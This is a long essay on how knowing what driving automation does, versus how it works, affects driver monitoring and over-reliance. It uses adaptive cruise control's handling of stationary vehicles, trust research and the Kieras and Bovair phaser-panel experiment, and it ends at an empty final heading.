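# Knowing what an automated system does and knowing how it works: effects on monitoring and over-reliance

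## What it means to know what a system does, and to know how it works

People who supervise automated systems in cars, cockpits, control rooms and offices watch the system work and step in when it goes wrong. They can understand the system in two ways. Functional understanding is knowing what a system does, when it does it and how to use it. Structural understanding is knowing the parts and processes that produce its behaviour well enough to work out what it will do in a new case. Many drivers use adaptive cruise control well for years without knowing how the car measures the distance to the vehicle in front.

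Users can be taught what a system does and how it works, and carmakers, airlines and regulators have to decide how much of each to teach. The right answer is not obvious, because someone who understands a machine might monitor it with better judgment or might feel entitled to monitor it less.

### Shallow and deep models

The terms "functional" and "structural" come from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) applies them to mental models, the mental pictures of a system that people use to explain and predict its behaviour. It calls functional models shallow, because the user knows how to operate the computer but not how it works in detail. Structural models are deep, and include how and why it works. In this account, deep models are also more complete, which matters most when something unexpected happens.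 For example, a person who can use a computer cannot necessarily fix one that fails to switch on. According to UC Irvine's course notes, *Mental models*, functional models suit everyday use, while structural models suit breakdowns but are hard to acquire from use alone.

Supervising a system is different from repairing it, though. A driver at 70 mph needs to anticipate a problem because she has no time to diagnose a radar. The advantage of deep models reported in this literature therefore applies to supervision only if they also help people foresee a failure and be watching when it happens.

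*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, an older report on the psychology of software use, describes a kind of model called a surrogate, which gives the same output as the real system for every input but makes no claim about what happens inside. A driver with a perfect surrogate of her cruise control would have memorised its response to every combination of speed, traffic and light. She could predict its behaviour as well as the engineer who built it, even in situations new to her, but could not explain any of it. Prediction therefore does not, in principle, require structural understanding, but in practice nobody has such a surrogate. The report cites the psychologist Richard Young's observation that an adequate one is very hard to construct even for a pocket calculator, and it describes experienced calculator users who disagreed about what a given series of key presses would do.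 Real functional knowledge covers only some cases, which raises the question of what people do in the others.

### A car approaches a stationary vehicle

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a chosen gap to a vehicle ahead. Suppose a car with ACC engaged is travelling at 70 mph toward a stationary vehicle in its lane.

Volvo's *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations*, written for owners of the EX30 electric car, warns that at high speeds adaptive cruise control (ACC) can misinterpret stationary vehicles, such as the tail of a queue, and will not slow down for them. One driver reads this and remembers that ACC may not brake for stopped cars. This is correct functional knowledge, and it might save her life.

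Another driver knows why. ACC commonly relies on radar, which measures how fast each object is approaching or receding along the line of sight. *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on detecting moving objects by radar, explains that the measured speed of a stationary object comes entirely from the car's own motion. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) closes at 5 metres per second on a vehicle ahead doing 25, and at 30 on a stopped vehicle or the bridge beyond it. It closes on a stationary object at an angle θ from the direction of travel at about v cos θ, where v is the car's own speed, so it closes on a roadside sign 10 degrees off to the side at 29.5 metres per second. Speed therefore distinguishes moving traffic from the scenery very well, but hardly helps to distinguish a stopped car from it.

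Knowing the direction of each echo would help, but radar measures direction poorly. *A Multi-Stage Clustering Framework for Automotive Radar Data* (2019) calls radar indispensable for ACC but names low angular resolution as its drawback, and *RaMOD* adds that strong echoes from stationary objects spread into neighbouring directions. An engineer who cares mainly about moving traffic can easily work around this by discarding the echoes whose speed fits the car's own motion. The 2019 framework filters out static detections before it groups the rest into objects.

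Both papers concern research software. The best account of a production system is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It describes the ACC of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, which combines radar with a camera. Ford designed the system not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected them. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Ford chose this design to avoid false alarms. At long range the software can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and braking hard in response endangers the traffic behind. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),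 the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes the same design and gives the same reason, but puts the threshold at 62 mph.

Now give both drivers some cases that neither has met.

A car that they have been following stops in the lane. The driver who knows only the rule about stopped cars may well expect ACC to fail, but the driver who knows the mechanism reasons that the software should keep this car as a target, because the sensors have registered it as moving. She is right, at least for the EX30. Volvo tells owners that when ACC follows a vehicle to a stop, their car stops behind it.

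Next, the car in front changes lane and uncovers a van that broke down ten minutes ago. Both drivers expect trouble, but only the one who knows the mechanism has grounds to expect the car to accelerate as well as fail to brake. ACC has lost its moving target and does not count the van as a new one, so it returns to its set speed, as it would on a clear road. In *Switching target vehicles with speed-controlling functions*, from an older manual, Volvo confirms this, warning that above about 30 km/h the car will accelerate towards the stationary vehicle, to the stored speed, unless the driver brakes.

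Finally, a lorry crosses the road at right angles. The rule from the manual covers stopped cars, so it does not apply here. The driver who knows about radar can reason that the lorry has almost no speed along her line of sight, so the gap closes at her own speed and the radar return resembles that of a bridge. She has reason to doubt that the system will respond, but she cannot be sure, because the camera may still identify the lorry. Her doubt is appropriate, since NHTSA describes Ford's ACC as designed to detect vehicles that are stationary or moving in the same direction as the car, which leaves out crossing traffic.

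Knowing how radar works would not tell a Mach-E driver that ACC does not slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. That limit reflects Ford's judgement about how many false alarms are tolerable, and other makers have judged differently. The older Volvo manual gives a limit of about 30 km/h, while Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* tells Model S owners that the car may not brake for a newly uncovered stationary vehicle, especially above 80 km/h. Drivers have to be told such figures, and Mach-E owners had little chance to learn theirs because, as the NTSB points out, Ford's manual did not state the limit. Owners who complained to NHTSA that their cars had not braked often described this as unexpected.

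Structural knowledge can also be wrong. Radar detects stationary objects and the software discards their echoes, but a popular short version of the story is that "radar can't see things that don't move". Someone who believes this will expect ACC to fail behind stationary vehicles at every speed, whereas the Ford restriction doesn't apply below 65 mph, where braking depends on whether the sensors confirm a hazard. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. By these definitions, "radar can't see stationary things" is unsound, while "the software discards stationary things" is sound but incomplete, because it omits the speed threshold and the exemption for vehicles that were moving earlier. People who believe either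 explanation would probably tell a researcher that they know how ACC works.

### Limits and duties

Knowledge of a system's limits can be functional or structural. A driver who learned from a list that "ACC may not respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed" has functional knowledge, while a driver who derived the same statement from how the filter works has structural knowledge. The two differ in whether they can extend the statement to new cases. A true-or-false question about stationary vehicles, the sort that many questionnaires contain, does not reveal this difference, so a researcher has to ask why the limit exists or pose a case that was not on the list.

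Lists can also be incomplete. Tesla lists sharp curves, bright light and poor visibility, then says the list is not exhaustive. A driver who has memorized it knows that there are other failures but has no way to guess what they are.

Role knowledge, the third kind, is knowing what the human must do whatever the system does, such as watching the road at all times. A driver can have this knowledge in full while knowing nothing about ACC except which button switches it on, and an engineer who can explain the radar filter perfectly could still believe that a glance at the road every ten seconds is enough. Manufacturers tend to mix these kinds of knowledge. Volvo opens its page on the limitations of ACC by naming the driver's responsibility as a main limitation of the system, then covers speed ranges, stationary queues and the combination of radar and camera, and refers readers to other sections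 for how detection works. If an owner studies that page and then drives more carefully, it is impossible to tell which part made the difference, because the owner has learned functional, limitation and role content together, with a little about sensors.

### Two clashes of vocabulary

In engineering psychology, "functional" can have a nearly opposite meaning. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, described work systems with an abstraction hierarchy, which runs from a system's purposes at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. "Functional" refers to purpose and belongs to the upper levels, while "physical" refers to the parts and belongs to the lower ones. *Work domain modeling of human-automation interaction for in-vehicle automation* (Zhang and Lintern, 2024) applies this hierarchy to cars. In its simplest example, a map, which is a physical resource, shows route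 information. This supports route planning, which makes driving more efficient, which serves personal mobility. The paper calls the whole hierarchy the "functional structure" of driving, a term that matches neither functional nor structural understanding as defined above. For ACC, the purpose would be something like travelling safely without constant work on the pedals, and the radar behind the bumper would be a physical resource. Structural understanding, in the sense that matters for supervision, is mostly knowledge of how the levels are linked.

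The other clash comes from structure-behaviour-function theory, which researchers in design and science education use to describe how people understand complex systems. In this theory, "structure" means only the parts, "behaviour" means the causal process by which the parts do their work, and "function" means what the system is for. A driver who can name the radar, the camera and the brake actuator knows the structure in that sense, but she does not have structural understanding, because she cannot say what happens to the radar echo from a stopped car. A study that reports teaching "structure" may therefore have taught only the names of the parts.

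### Partial automation and the supervising driver

Most of the evidence on drivers concerns partial automation, which is Level 2 on a scale by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 1 the car controls either speed or steering, as with ACC by itself. At Level 2 it controls both together, typically by adding lane centring to ACC, and the driver must supervise continuously. At Level 3 the car performs the whole driving task, though a human must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the car needs no human supervision within stated conditions.

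The SAE standard, as the NTSB quotes it, defines Level 2 systems as having only a limited ability to detect and respond to objects and events, so they will always miss some. The driver's main job becomes monitoring the automation and taking control when it misses a hazard. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, but their duty stays the same. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) tells customers that the car requires their full attention and that they must be ready to resume control at any time.

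A takeover, in which the driver resumes manual control, may or may not follow a request from the car. According to Ford, when BlueCruise can no longer detect lane markings, it uses the display and a series of tones to prompt the driver to resume control. The car may give no such prompt when it approaches a stationary vehicle at 70 mph, because ACC filters out the object by design and so registers no fault. A separate collision-warning system may still sound, perhaps late. The filter therefore affects the driver's duty as well as the car's braking, because a driver who knows about it knows that this failure can be silent. In its article, Ford mentions radar and cameras and acknowledges that the technology cannot always avoid road hazards, but does not mention stationary vehicles.

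### Measuring monitoring, trust and over-reliance

Monitoring means checking the system and its surroundings to notice when to intervene. Researchers cannot observe noticing directly, so they use indirect measures. In cars, the most common is gaze, measured as how much of the time the driver looks at the road and how long glances away last. Other studies introduce a fault and record whether and how soon people detect it, or count how often people check the underlying information before accepting a decision aid's recommendation.

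Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention. The Mach-E's camera treats a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away, and the NTSB found that a glance at the road of a fifth of a second resets the clock. A driver could therefore spend about 4 per cent of the time looking at the road and never receive a warning. The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight. Researchers also differ on where a driver supervising the automation should look. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a display that showed how close the automation was to its limits, and they counted more looks at the instrument panel before a handover as better attention. Those looks would count as lapses in a study that scores eyes on the road.

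Trust is an attitude, a person's belief that the system will serve their goals under uncertainty. Researchers usually measure it by asking people; Monsaingeon and colleagues had drivers rate their trust from 0 to 10. Reliance is behaviour, and it often rises and falls with trust, but a driver who distrusts ACC may still rely on it because she is tired. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, so measuring only whether trust went up or down does not show whether calibration improved.

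Over-reliance means depending on automation more, or checking it less, than its reliability in that situation justifies, so identifying it requires a standard as well as a measurement. The NTSB defines it as a driver using the system without properly monitoring it, or using it in situations for which it is not designed. The formal standard at Level 2 is constant supervision. No driver would meet that standard if it were taken literally, because people glance away in ordinary driving too. A comparison with the same drivers in manual control, or with a group that received different instruction, is therefore more informative than a raw count of glances.

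Knowledge, trust and performance also may not change together within a single experiment, so it matters to record them separately. Monsaingeon and colleagues followed 40 drivers through repeated simulator sessions over three weeks. A display of the automation's limits improved drivers' knowledge of the automation, but that knowledge did not necessarily make them drive better when the automation suspended itself and they had to take over.

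### How to classify a study

Researchers use "mental model", "system knowledge" and "understanding" to mean very different things, so the term in a study's title is a poor guide to what the study tested. It is safer to look at what the researchers taught or asked their participants, and to sort that content into four kinds.

| Content | What participants learned or answered | Example for ACC and a stationary vehicle |
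|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the system does, when, and how to operate it | "ACC slows the car to keep the gap you have set." |
| Structural | The parts and processes that produce the behaviour | "The software discards echoes that match the car's own motion, because most come from signs and bridges." |
| Limitation | The conditions in which the system fails | "At high speed ACC may not brake for a stationary vehicle." |
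| Role | What the human must do | "Watch the road at all times and be ready to brake." |

Content about a system's limitations also counts as structural if it explains the mechanism behind them, and as functional if it only lists them. A list of parts counts as structural only if it explains what the parts do. A lesson that mixes several kinds of content, as the Volvo page does, gets several labels, and any effect is attributed to the mixture as a whole. The questionnaire that Monsaingeon and colleagues used to score "mental models" asked how the automation functions in different situations, so by these rules it measured functional and limitation knowledge. It would not show whether a driver knew why fog stops the car from detecting the vehicle ahead.

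## Why each kind of understanding might change monitoring

Knowing about ACC makes driving safer only if it changes where the driver looks or when she brakes. Psychologists have several theories of how that might happen, most of them older than partial automation. The theories differ on whether a driver who understands how the system works will watch the road better or worse than one who knows only what it does.

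Researchers who ran a simulator experiment on driver instruction in Japan state the problem as δ = α − α′, where α is the situation awareness that the driving context requires, α′ is the awareness that the driver achieves, and δ is the difference. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the car, understanding what it means for the drive and predicting what will happen next. On an empty motorway, α is fairly low. It jumps when the vehicle ahead starts to change lane, because adaptive cruise control (ACC) may be about to lose its target.

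The driver cannot observe α, so she has to estimate it, and what she knows about the system affects her estimate. If she thinks ACC brakes for everything, she will underestimate α and settle for too little attention. Averaging δ over a whole drive hides when the driver was attentive, because the result is just average α minus average α′. A driver who watches hardest at the critical moments gets the same score as one who spreads the same amount of attention evenly.

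### What trust rests on

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, meaning the algorithms behind its behaviour and whether they suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

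Performance corresponds roughly to functional understanding, though functional understanding also includes knowing which button to press. Process corresponds roughly to structural understanding. Purpose belongs to neither, but a driver who knows that engineers designed ACC for following traffic has some reason to doubt it in other situations.

The difference between performance and process matters because a system can build up a good record with almost no evidence about some situations. A driver who relies on performance has reason to trust ACC more after every uneventful trip. After 5,000 miles she has an excellent record, but hardly any of it involves approaching a stationary vehicle at 70 mph. A driver who knows that the software discards echoes from stationary objects can see that the record has no bearing on that case.

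Lee and See call this property of trust "specificity". Trust with high temporal specificity follows the automation's capability from moment to moment, rather than reflecting only the long-run average. Structural knowledge ought to make the driver's trust more specific, so that she trusts ACC behind a moving lorry and stops trusting it when the lorry pulls out, even if her average level of trust doesn't change.

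They also expect operators to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand and which seems able to meet their goals in the current situation. The second condition should help drivers trust the system only where it can cope, but the first suggests that an explanation may raise trust simply by making the machine understandable. Some of the experiments they review are consistent with this. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error did, and people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. Because operators can plan around a fault they know about, a driver who can explain why ACC ignores stopped cars might trust it more than one who has only been surprised when it does. That extra trust would be reasonable only if her explanation covered the failures she later meets.

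People can sometimes calibrate their trust in a system without knowing how it works. Lee and See describe pilots who used a partly reliable display that predicted aircraft movements. Knowing that the display was not completely reliable, a fact about its performance that can be taught in one sentence, helped the pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention suitably between the prediction and the raw data.

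Trust in automation can reinforce itself, because people may check a highly trusted system less often, see fewer of its faults and so trust it more. In *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019) used a driving simulator to study how such trust can become dangerous. Participants drove at 100 km/h with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which safely handled two scenarios of about 20 minutes each. At the end of a third, a trailer ahead swerved around a stopped vehicle that ACC was unlikely to brake for. Five of the ten drivers with usable data hit the stopped vehicle. Among the nine who braked before any impact, higher trust went with later braking (a correlation of 0.75).

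The sample of nine drivers was very small, and the measure of trust was flawed. Drivers pressed paddles on the steering wheel to report doubt, so a driver who forgot the paddles was counted as trusting the system completely. Liu and colleagues suggest that drivers over-trust a system when they do not properly understand what it is for, how it works and what it can do, but their experiment did not vary what drivers knew.

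Trust is also only one reason people rely on automation. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) describes a driver who uses the automation if her trust is high enough, her perceived risk is low enough, or her workload is high enough, each compared with a personal threshold. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to 16 people in a simulator, and for most of them the decision depended on trust, perceived risk or both. Because any one condition is enough, a lesson that lowers a driver's trust will not stop her using the system if the road still looks safe to her. However, the model covers only whether the automation is on, and a driver who switches it on may still watch it closely.

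### Rules and reasoning

Jens Rasmussen, who developed the abstraction hierarchy, also divided human control of machines into three levels. Skill-based control runs without conscious attention, as when an experienced driver stays in her lane. In rule-based control, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule. In knowledge-based control, no stored rule fits, so the person has to reason from a mental model of how the system works. Lee and See link the last two levels to trust. Trust based on rules and categories works well in normal operation but can collapse in abnormal conditions, whereas analytic trust draws on a model of the system and takes more mental effort.

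The same event can prompt either kind of control. When the car ahead changes lane, one driver holds her foot over the brake because she has learned a rule to do so, and another because she reasons that ACC will lose its target. If the car ahead instead turns off at a junction, the second driver can apply the same reasoning, but the first may not recognise the situation as one her rule covers.

Rules can also mislead people who have nothing else to go on. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge in light of an emergency procedure written for the accidents its designers anticipated. A colleague described the crew searching for the right procedure, though nobody had written one for what was happening.

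But drivers seldom have time to reason. At 30 metres per second, a broken-down van that comes into view 90 metres ahead is three seconds away, so structural knowledge helps only if the driver did the reasoning earlier and remembers the conclusion as a rule. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen similarly say that displays should not force people to think at a higher level than the task demands. By that principle, an instructor would teach rules for known failures and explain the mechanism only for cases the rules don't cover.

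Structural knowledge could also work earlier, by changing what a driver expects to see. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies to driving the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and acts on the errors. Broad predictions sharpen narrow ones, so a driver who knows she is about to cross an intersection can better predict where and when pedestrians will step out. A driver who expects ACC to lose its target should likewise be looking at the gap as it opens. The theory plausibly explains how knowing a mechanism could improve the timing of attention, but any accurate expectation would have the same effect, including one learned from a list.

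### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

These accounts all assume that a driver with the right expectations can stay attentive. Bainbridge (1983) gives reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial process control. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She also expects that operators will stop monitoring automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

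The half-hour figure does not transfer directly to cars, because a motorway changes constantly, unlike a steady dial, and even a bored driver has things to look at. But the automation rarely fails, and in that respect the driver's task resembles the operator's. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment three decades later, used case studies from three domains and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

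Bainbridge argued that a person monitoring a complex operation has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. But she doubted that classroom teaching could provide lasting knowledge. People who learn theory without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it, and will forget much of the rest because they never practise retrieving it during the task. This applies especially to structural knowledge. An owner uses the ACC buttons on every trip but may go a year without needing to think about radar. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a human to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

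In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the resulting failures "misuse" and "disuse", terms that researchers still use. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using automation, commonly because of false alarms. Ford's stationary-vehicle filter prevents false braking that might discourage drivers from using ACC, but it also introduces a silent failure that a driver who over-relies on ACC will not catch.

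Parasuraman and Riley list these influences on monitoring: workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and how noticeable its state indicators are. All of these belong to the task and the machine, so if they dominate, what the driver knows may hardly matter. The experiments that Lee and See review fit this view quite well. People whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures, but people who had several tasks and highly reliable automation missed many. A repeat of the multitask experiment with highly experienced pilots gave the same result. In another such experiment, ten minutes of manual control partway through substantially improved people's detection of later failures, though they were taught nothing about how the automation worked.

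### A worked example

How much could a driver gain by knowing when to look? The figures here are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Suppose that hazards which the automation cannot handle arise once per 100 hours of driving, and that 90 per cent of them fall in the 5 per cent of driving time marked by a recognisable cue, such as the vehicle ahead starting to change lane. In 100 hours, the five cued hours contain 0.9 hazards and the other 95 contain 0.1. The rates are:

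- with the cue: 0.9 ÷ 5 = 0.18 per hour
- without the cue: 0.1 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.001 per hour

An hour with the cue is about 170 times as dangerous as an hour without it. A driver who knows how the system works can recognise the cue and turn her attention to it.

Now suppose that only 50 per cent of hazards are cued, but she still believes the figure is 90. The rate without the cue is 0.5 ÷ 95, or about 0.005 per hour, which is five times what she assumes. Whether this error makes her monitoring worse depends on what she does with the attention she saves. The table compares three drivers who each meet ten hazards in 1,000 hours. Each is assumed to catch every hazard that arises while she is attentive and miss the rest.

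| How the driver watches | Hazards missed per 1,000 hours if 90% are cued | If 50% are cued |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive 70% of the time, cue or no cue | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Attentive 70% of the time overall, but always during the cue | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Always attentive during the cue, 20% of the time otherwise | 0.8 | 4.0 |

The second driver does better than the first, who watches evenly, in both columns, even though she is wrong about the cue in the last one. She has moved her attention without reducing the total. The third driver uses the cue as a reason to relax and is attentive for only 24 per cent of the drive. She still does better than the even watcher if 90 per cent of hazards are cued, but does worse once the share drops below 62.5 per cent. The even watcher's result is the same in both columns because it does not depend on any belief about cues. That independence is the main advantage of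 teaching drivers their role, which is to watch the road at all times, rather than the mechanism.

The third driver is also unlikely to discover her mistake soon. If half of all hazards are uncued, she will meet an uncued hazard every 200 hours on average. If they arrive at random, she has a 37 per cent chance of meeting none in the first 200 hours.

The figure of 0.8 is optimistic because it assumes that she notices every cue, and a driver looking at her phone will not see an indicator flashing ahead. If she misses the cues for 40 per cent of the cued periods and stays only 20 per cent attentive during those periods, she misses about 3.7 hazards per 1,000 hours with 90 per cent of hazards cued, which is worse than the even watcher. Knowing when to look helps her only if she watches the road enough to notice the cues.

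A driver can use a cue without structural knowledge, since Volvo's warning about newly uncovered vehicles supplies one directly. Structural knowledge can add cues that the manual leaves out, and its value depends on how many failures the manual omits and how many of those the driver can work out.

### Feeling that one understands

People overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood the way 48 items, such as can openers and zips, work. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding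 again, their ratings fell.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise describes adults as judging their knowledge of procedures much more accurately than their ability to explain. A driver can therefore judge fairly well whether she knows how to set the following distance, but she is less likely to notice that she does not know how the car tells a stopped van from a bridge.

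Part of the problem may be that people mistake knowing what a system does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone pairing a phone with a speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions rather than an explanation of short-range radio. People asked about a mechanism may instead answer the easier question of whether they can use the device. By this reasoning, years of successful driving with ACC could convince an owner that she understands how it works.

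*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) connects the illusion to misuse of automation and to trust that is too high or too low. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that extra explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) adds that people mistake the feeling of understanding for the ability to intervene. A driver who made that mistake might look away for longer because she was sure she could step in. However, these arguments concern people who use AI software, and a driver regularly discovers her mistakes by looking through the windscreen.

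The illusion shows that people believe they have structural knowledge when they do not, not that real structural knowledge is harmful. A short lesson could increase this belief faster than it increases the knowledge. Making people explain the mechanism reduces the belief, so an instructor could have drivers explain how their system works. In *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training*, Miller (2022) proposed a similar exercise to assess what drivers understand about their assistance systems, as part of a planned simulator study.

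### Three rival predictions

One prediction is that structural knowledge improves the timing of attention. Drivers who know the mechanism should look at the road more during cued moments than drivers who know only the functions, and should intervene earlier. The difference should be clearest for failures they were not told about, because a good list works as well as knowing the mechanism for the others. Their total time looking at the road may not change, so a study that reports only average looking time could miss the benefit.

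On a second view, structural knowledge makes drivers trust the system more and check it less. Once they know the mechanism, the system seems intelligible and its faults seem predictable, so they feel able to cope. Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining a decision aid's errors can increase reliance on it, which fits this view. The harm should appear mostly in failures that the explanation does not cover, as it does for the third driver in the table.

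Glance counts alone will not show which of these explanations is right, because both allow for less looking when there is no cue. Less looking doesn't prove over-reliance either. Lee and See mention a proposal that operators may be monitoring optimally when they balance the burden of checking against the probability of failure, a pattern called eutactic. An experiment to distinguish the two explanations would have to include both a cued and an uncued failure. Better timing should improve performance on the cued failure, while excessive trust should worsen it on the uncued one, and the same driver could show both effects.

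Finally, neither kind of knowledge may make much difference, because attention fades regardless of what drivers know. Drivers taught differently would then score differently on a knowledge test but watch and brake alike. They might also behave differently at first and converge as the drive goes on, which a ten-minute simulator session would probably not reveal. Even if a long session showed no difference between the groups, the drivers might simply have forgotten their lessons, as Bainbridge warns can happen with theory learned in a classroom. The researcher would have to test their knowledge again afterwards to find out whether they had forgotten the lessons or had lost attention despite remembering them.

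## Experiments on learning to operate a device

Bainbridge doubted that operators would remember theory they seldom used. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested how well people retain and use structural knowledge of a simple machine. They taught all the participants to operate it but told only half how it worked inside, and retested both groups a week later.

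### The phaser bank

The machine was a control panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. A rote group of twenty people learned only which controls to use and in what order. A model group of another twenty first learned that the panel fired the phasers (energy weapons) of the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek*.

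A few pages of text and a block diagram explained the mechanism. Power flows from the ship to an energy booster, which charges a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector connects one accumulator to the phaser bank, and that accumulator's button releases the energy. The booster and the main accumulator each have a light that comes on only if the component is working and receiving energy. The secondary accumulator has no light, so the only way to check it is to try firing. The model group had to answer all 12 quiz questions correctly before going on.

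Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. In some malfunctions, participants could still fire the phasers using the other accumulator, while in the rest they had to report a fault and shut the system down. They practised each procedure until they got it right three times in a row.

Kieras and Bovair deliberately made four of the procedures inefficient. For example, if the booster is dead, its light stays off when the power goes on, and firing is impossible. Participants were still taught to select an accumulator and press its button before reporting the fault. Anyone who understood what the light meant could skip those steps.

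Participants took a 16-trial test straight after training, repeated it with instructions to shorten the procedures where they could, and took it again a week later. They had no diagram to look at and no feedback.

| Measure | Model group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures, after one week | 78% | 71% |
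| Trials on which participants used a shortcut | 10% | 2% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Shortcuts were possible on a quarter of the trials. A week after training, the model group used 48 per cent of the available shortcuts and the rote group 16 per cent, so the model group could still apply some of its structural knowledge. The instruction to find shortcuts also seemed to confuse the rote group, whose accuracy fell from 70 to 60 per cent, while the model group's stayed at about 81 per cent.

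The saving in training time came mostly from a few procedures, and the groups differed significantly on only three: the first one they learned, the first that involved a failure of the main accumulator, and the first that involved a failure of the secondary accumulator. When the secondary accumulator failed and the main one still worked, the model group needed 137 seconds to learn what to do and the rote group needed 380. The diagram shows two routes to the phaser bank, so someone who has studied it can guess that they should use the other route, but the rote group had to memorise an eight-step sequence with no apparent reason behind it.

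The model group saved about 760 seconds over all ten procedures but had spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the model, so it took about six minutes longer in total. Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, later described the time spent and the time saved as roughly the same, which understates the difference, though he notes that nobody had optimised the lesson. At 76 seconds saved per procedure, the group would have made up the lesson time after about 15 procedures. The better reason to teach the model is that people who knew it made fewer errors and could improve on their instructions.

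### Errors that the model did not prevent

The model group was less likely than the rote group to press the button for an accumulator that had not been selected, which makes no sense to anyone who has seen the diagram. But it was more likely to report the device as inoperable without pressing a firing button to check. This mistake accounted for 28 per cent of the model group's errors and 5 per cent of the rote group's. Although the model group made fewer errors overall, it also made this one on a larger share of all trials, about 5 per cent compared with under 2 per cent for the rote group.

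Kieras and Bovair conclude that a device model can impair some aspects of performance. They do not explain this error, but it resembles overuse of a shortcut. A participant who has learned to read faults from the lights may stop testing her conclusions, even when a test takes only one button press.

Both groups did badly when the phaser bank itself failed. The main accumulator's light was on, so the accumulator was working and the fault had to lie beyond it. Switching to the secondary accumulator could not help, because both feed the same phaser bank. The model group had the knowledge to work this out, and both groups had learned the correct procedure, yet most people in each group tried the secondary accumulator. A week after training, 11 per cent of the model group and 21 per cent of the rote group handled the failure correctly. The difference means little with fewer than 20 people in each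 group, but the model had clearly not helped. Participants seem to have reduced several procedures to one rule, which was to try the other accumulator before giving up, and most of the model group followed it even though it contradicted what they knew about the device's structure.

### Working out the procedures

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the model helped because participants who forgot a step could work it out again from the diagram. In a second experiment, ten new participants were taught no procedures and had to discover how to operate the panel while thinking aloud. Only five of them had studied the phaser model.

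Firing from the main accumulator took at least seven actions, and the model group averaged 7.4 on its first attempt. The only member who exceeded the minimum had tried to fire before switching on the power, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge, which was a sensible mistake for someone reasoning from the model. Four of the five people without the model began with the secondary accumulator, which took at least five actions to fire from, and they averaged 26. They worked from left to right or tried every combination.

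Kieras and Bovair then introduced malfunctions. On the first run through them, the model group averaged 9.2 actions per malfunction and the rote group 23.1. By its third run, the rote group averaged 8.2, about the same as the model group on its second. The rote group therefore learned equally efficient procedures through practice, but after many failed attempts. A driver cannot learn about stationary vehicles by failing repeatedly, so she needs either to understand the mechanism well enough to infer the danger or to be told about it.

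The two groups also talked about the panel differently. All five people in the rote group described it as unreliable or arbitrary ("It seems totally random"), and three suspected the experimenters of tricking them. Some guessed that the device worked on every other trial. The model group mostly attributed the same behaviour to faults in particular components. Some of these explanations were wrong, and four of the five people in this group stated at least one false belief about the mechanism, such as that the selector switched the main accumulator on.

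### Relevance rather than depth

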